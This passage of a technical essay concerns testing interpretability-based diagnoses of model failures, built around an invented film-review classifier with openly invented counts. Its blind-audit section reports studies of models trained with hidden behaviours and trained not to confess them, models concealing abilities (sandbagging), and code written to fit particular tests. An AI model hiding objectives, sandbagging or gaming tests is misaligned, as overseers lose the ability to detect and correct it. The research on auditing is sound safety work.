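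Méloux and colleagues studied connections between attention heads and MLP layers, which are fixed parts of the model. Feature graphs can also vary because their features come from training a second network from random starting values. Redrawing the prompts can't measure this variation, since every graph would use the same features. The direct test is to train a second transcoder from a different random start and check whether the same path appears. This is now practical for a small model, since Draye and colleagues trained theirs in less than a day.

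## Testing whether the diagnosis is right

Even a graph that matches the model can lead to a wrong diagnosis, because people label the features, group them and decide which path explains the failure. Those choices need separate tests.

Suppose a classifier labels 40 negative film reviews positive, and all 40 mention Lena Frost, an actor invented for this example. Graphs of these errors contain a group of features that an analyst labels "Lena Frost", with strong arrows to "positive". The analyst concludes that the classifier judges reviews by her name, as GPT-2 did after Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in its training data. But the features may instead respond to praise for anyone's acting, and critics may often praise Frost in films they otherwise dislike. In that case, the classifier is giving too much weight to relevant evidence.

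The counts in this table are invented. One column shows results that would confirm the diagnosis, and the other shows results that would refute it. The "other reviews" are 200 positive reviews that don't mention Frost and that the classifier classifies correctly.

| Test | Confirms | Refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on new reviews that name Frost | 94 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Features active on new reviews that praise another actor | 4 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
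| Errors corrected by ablating the features | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Errors corrected by ablating random features | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Errors corrected by ablating equally influential features | 26 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Other reviews misjudged after ablating the features | 3 of 200 | 46 of 200 |
| Other reviews misjudged after ablating equally influential features | 49 of 200 | 51 of 200 |
| Errors corrected by replacing Frost's name with an unknown one | 29 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
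| New negative reviews that turn positive when her name is added | 38 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Errors corrected by turning praise of Frost into criticism | 7 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

### Checking the label

A label should hold on texts the analyst did not use to choose it, including texts likely to expose a mistake. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used a language model to write such texts. The model found words related to a concept that have several senses, then wrote passages using them in a sense unrelated to the concept. For Frost, these could be reviews that mention frost on a window.

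In the example, reviews that praise other actors are the more revealing test. Both patterns have high recall, meaning that the features are active on most reviews that name Frost. They differ in precision, the share of active cases in which the label is correct:

precision if confirmed = 94 / (94 + 4) ≈ 0.96

precision if refuted = 91 / (91 + 68) ≈ 0.57

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that a feature that does well on only one of these measures probably represents a broader or narrower category than its label. Here, high recall and low precision suggest that the features represent something broader than one actor. An analyst who checked the features only against reviews that don't discuss the acting would have missed this.

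### Stating the prediction first

Before an intervention, the analyst should write down which features to change, by how much, and what result would count against the diagnosis. Otherwise the analyst could easily try several settings and report the one that worked. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of each steering method using half of their instructions and scored the method on the other half. An analyst with 40 errors could similarly adjust the intervention on 20 and report the result on the other 20.

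The measure also needs to be chosen in advance. Karvonen and colleagues used edited prompts to investigate unexpected behaviour, and they set one yes-or-no question per case to score every response. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved by 15 or less, leaving out results in between. Wide margins like these are sensible for small samples. If the true correction rate is 50%, chance alone can easily shift the rate measured in 40 reviews by 15 points.

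A prediction made in advance helps test a diagnosis only if a rival explanation predicts a different result. The analyst might correctly predict that ablating the "Lena Frost" features will fix most of the errors. But the ablation fixes 30 of the 40 errors whether the features represent her name or praise for acting, because they push the model towards "positive" in either case.

### Controls and side effects

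Control features show how much an intervention would achieve without the diagnosis. Birardi and Paulo used random features that matched their labelled groups in number and layer and came from outside every group related to the subject. They ran the same search for the best strength on the controls and kept the best of three random sets. Across all pairs of states, the labelled groups redirected 72.8% of answers to the intended capital, compared with 0.7% for random features. Features chosen only for their influence, with the same total influence as the labelled groups, redirected 4.2%.

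In three of the four subjects tested, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. Disrupting an answer is much easier than steering a model to a particular new one, so a fall in the wrong answer's score is weak evidence for a diagnosis.

This is a particular problem for a classifier with two labels, where disrupting one answer produces the other. In the example, ablating equally influential control features unrelated to Frost still corrects 26 or 27 errors. The main difference is in the side effects. If the diagnosis is right, ablating the name features causes errors on only 3 of the 200 other reviews, while ablating the controls causes errors on 49. If it is wrong, ablating the supposed name features causes errors on 46, because they carry evidence that the classifier relies on.

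A repair can also damage abilities that the original task does not measure. *AxBench* guards against this by having a language model rate each steered response from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response rated 2, 2 and 0 scores zero, although its average rating is 1.3. Analysts testing a repair should likewise report the worst-affected ability as well as the average. For instance, if the film classifier is part of a larger model, the repaired model should still be able to say which films Frost appeared in.

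### Changing the suspected cue

The last three rows of the table show tests of the diagnosis on edited text. If the classifier relies on Frost's name, removing it should correct errors, adding it should create them, and reversing what the review says about her acting should matter less. In the refuting pattern, the name makes almost no difference, but turning praise into criticism corrects 33 of 40 errors.

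Karvonen and colleagues describe a real case in which Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". It often said that the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, caused the error too, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These edits are good evidence that Gemma relied on the names' meanings instead of working through the arithmetic.

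Each edit should change only one thing, and someone else should be able to reproduce its effect. For example, replacing Frost's name with another name is better than deleting the sentence that contains it, because deletion also removes what the critic thought of her. When Karvonen and colleagues checked their edits, about a tenth changed more than one thing, and about a tenth had effects that others couldn't reproduce.

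Edits to the text and interventions on features test different parts of the diagnosis. If replacing the name corrects 29 errors but ablating the features corrects only 3, the shortcut is real but the graph may have identified the wrong features. When both work, the analyst should check that they correct errors on mostly the same reviews.

### Blind audits of planted flaws

The best test of a diagnostic method is whether people or AI agents can use it to find a flaw that someone else planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to exploiting its reward during training. But human audits are hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards.

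In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained all 56 not to confess to the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses about the behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

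The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary chat interface. Success rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. This tool needed no access to the target's internals. Five tools that did use the internals, including SAEs, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. These five tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5–3.8 points worse with them. SAEs helped little on any group.

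SAEs could still help with individual behaviours. In one group, the agent detected opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without them and 8 of 16 with them, because features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. With tools that generated varied prompts, however, it succeeded 15 times. In another case, SAE features related to the format of programming competitions were a good clue that the model was writing code to fit particular tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of following the clue, and did not reach the right diagnosis.

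Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would flag a sound model. Such false alarms can be common. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. At first the team classified only one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. With more tools, it classified two of the five correctly. The researchers tried SAEs only after the answers were known, and they warn that a method's success at that stage is weak evidence that it would have worked in the blind test.

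Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural shortcuts. Karvonen and colleagues explain that training a flaw into a model often makes it represent concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. A feature for Lena Frost would not seem out of place in a review that mentions her. *AuditBench* did not test attribution graphs, so its results are only indirect evidence about them.

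### Benchmarks with known circuits

Researchers can test more directly whether a method finds the right parts of a model if they already know the model's circuit. They can get a known circuit by compiling a program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits with more realistic weights.

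The transformer was trained to match a known circuit. Replacing an internal value with its value on another input, in both the transformer and the circuit, had to produce the same output from each. Replacing values in parts of the transformer meant to lie outside the circuit had to leave the output unchanged. Without this second requirement, those parts sometimes contributed to the output. For the 16 main models, training continued until both requirements held on every validation example.

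Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used a model built this way to test methods for ranking connections. The score is the chance that a connection inside the true circuit ranks above one outside it:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 |
| Quick gradient estimates | 0.73–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients on activations, as in sparse feature circuits | 0.81 |

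The best method is clearly informative, but it still ranks the wrong connection first in about a fifth of such pairs. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections separately can miss their joint effects. These results come from only one model, so the methods could rank differently elsewhere.

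A second part of *MIB* tests whether a method can locate a particular concept, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers replace the chosen features with their values from another prompt and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. When the concept was the answer itself, on easy science questions, Gemma 2 2B's output matched the algorithm's prediction 70% of the time with SAE features and 82% with neurons, averaged over layers. A method that learned its directions from labelled examples reached 88%.

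*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects each improved circuit finding. Allowing nonlinear transformations improved methods for locating concepts.

However, these benchmarks test only part of what a diagnosis requires. Each *InterpBench* model performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition, the problem that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to solve. *MIB*'s test of whether methods can locate concepts leaves out every example the model gets wrong. A high score on that test is evidence that a method can find a concept when the model answers correctly, but not that it can explain a failure.

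### Comparison with cheaper methods

Feature graphs require a second network, so they should offer some advantage over methods that don't. *AxBench* compared SAEs with such methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using hundreds of concepts taken from lists of SAE features. Prompting was best at making a model include a concept in its output, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best methods for detecting a concept in text was to subtract the average internal vector of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

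Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark treated SAEs unfairly by relying on poor labels. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches that also seemed able to affect the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting. This is good evidence that better labels and selection help. But keeping the 50 best matches favours concepts that the SAE represents well, and an analyst investigating a failure can't choose the concept on that basis. Their method also needs labelled data, and avoiding that need is one of the main reasons to use an SAE.

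Steering and detection are different from diagnosis, so these results don't settle whether graphs are useful. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing diagnosis when they had AI agents predict the effects of prompt edits, and the tools for reading activations did not help. For Gemma 3 27B, every tool and setting changed the agent's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but they misled the agent about as often. The agents were not allowed to intervene on activations, since doing so could come close to running the edit itself.

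Running the edits is often cheaper. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations included 5–15 experiments and cost about $1–2 in fees for the investigating model. Replacing the name in 40 reviews would take a few minutes and directly test the main claim of the Frost diagnosis.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools suggest causes that nobody would otherwise consider, which supporters of interpretability often say is its main value. They took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. One case was a misreported tool result like the one in Claude Opus 4.6, and both models guessed its cause first every time. Four cases are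 too few to show that tools never suggest anything new, but a diagnosis should at least be compared with what a capable model can guess from the failure alone.

The case for using a graph is stronger when the suspected cause is difficult to edit, such as whether a model has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. But then there is no simple experiment to check the graph. The best reason to trust it would be that graphs had correctly diagnosed other failures whose causes were known.

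### Agreement between analysts

If two people read the same graph and reach different diagnoses, at least one is probably relying on something other than the graph. To guard against this, Tan and colleagues had two authors verify each finding independently.

Raw agreement can look better than it is when one diagnosis is common. In Tan and colleagues' set of 20 instruction-following failures, the three patterns made up 70%, 25% and 5% of cases. Two people who assigned patterns at random in these proportions would agree on about

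0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² ≈ 0.56

of cases, so a raw agreement rate of 60% would be little better than chance. Agreement after discussion is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who work separately, because the discussion may lead both to the same mistake.

A better design would give several analysts the graphs without telling them the suspected cue. Each analyst would write down which edits should change the model's answer, and someone else would then run the edits. This would measure whether the analysts' predictions are correct as well as whether they agree. Including some graphs from models without the shortcut would also show how often analysts report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

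### How much evidence each use needs

A single graph is enough to form a hypothesis. If the "Lena Frost" label is wrong, the analyst loses the time spent testing it. A rough graph with many error nodes can still be useful for forming hypotheses, as long as nobody reports the explanation it suggests as the cause.

Editing a model requires much more, because a mistaken edit can harm people whose inputs have nothing to do with the original failure. The edit should pass all the tests in the Frost example on reviews that weren't used to design it, and the developers should repeat the tests on the final model. They should also compare the edit with simpler repairs, such as replacing actors' names before classification. An edit can be worth making even if its explanation is incomplete, as long as the developers describe it as a tested repair rather than proof of the cause.

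Certifying that a model is free of a shortcut is harder still, because it requires evidence that something is absent. Failing to find a feature for Frost's name is weak evidence, since the transcoder may have missed it or its effect may lie in an error node. Edits to the text provide a clearer limit. If adding her name changed 1% of answers, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 randomly chosen reviews would be

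0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Finding no change in 300 reviews is reasonable evidence that changes occur in less than about 1% of cases, but only for this name and similar reviews. The classifier might still rely on another actor, a director or a film studio.

A clean audit also means little unless the auditor usually finds such flaws. Suppose that 20% of models have a hidden flaw, and that an audit detects 58% of flaws, the best overall rate in *AuditBench*, without ever raising a false alarm. The chance that a model still has a flaw after passing is

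(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 0.10

On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, average success across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance of a hidden problem only from 20% to 16%. Current methods can't establish that a model uses no shortcuts, but they can support narrower claims, for example that replacing any name on a given list changes fewer than 1% of answers on a given type of review.
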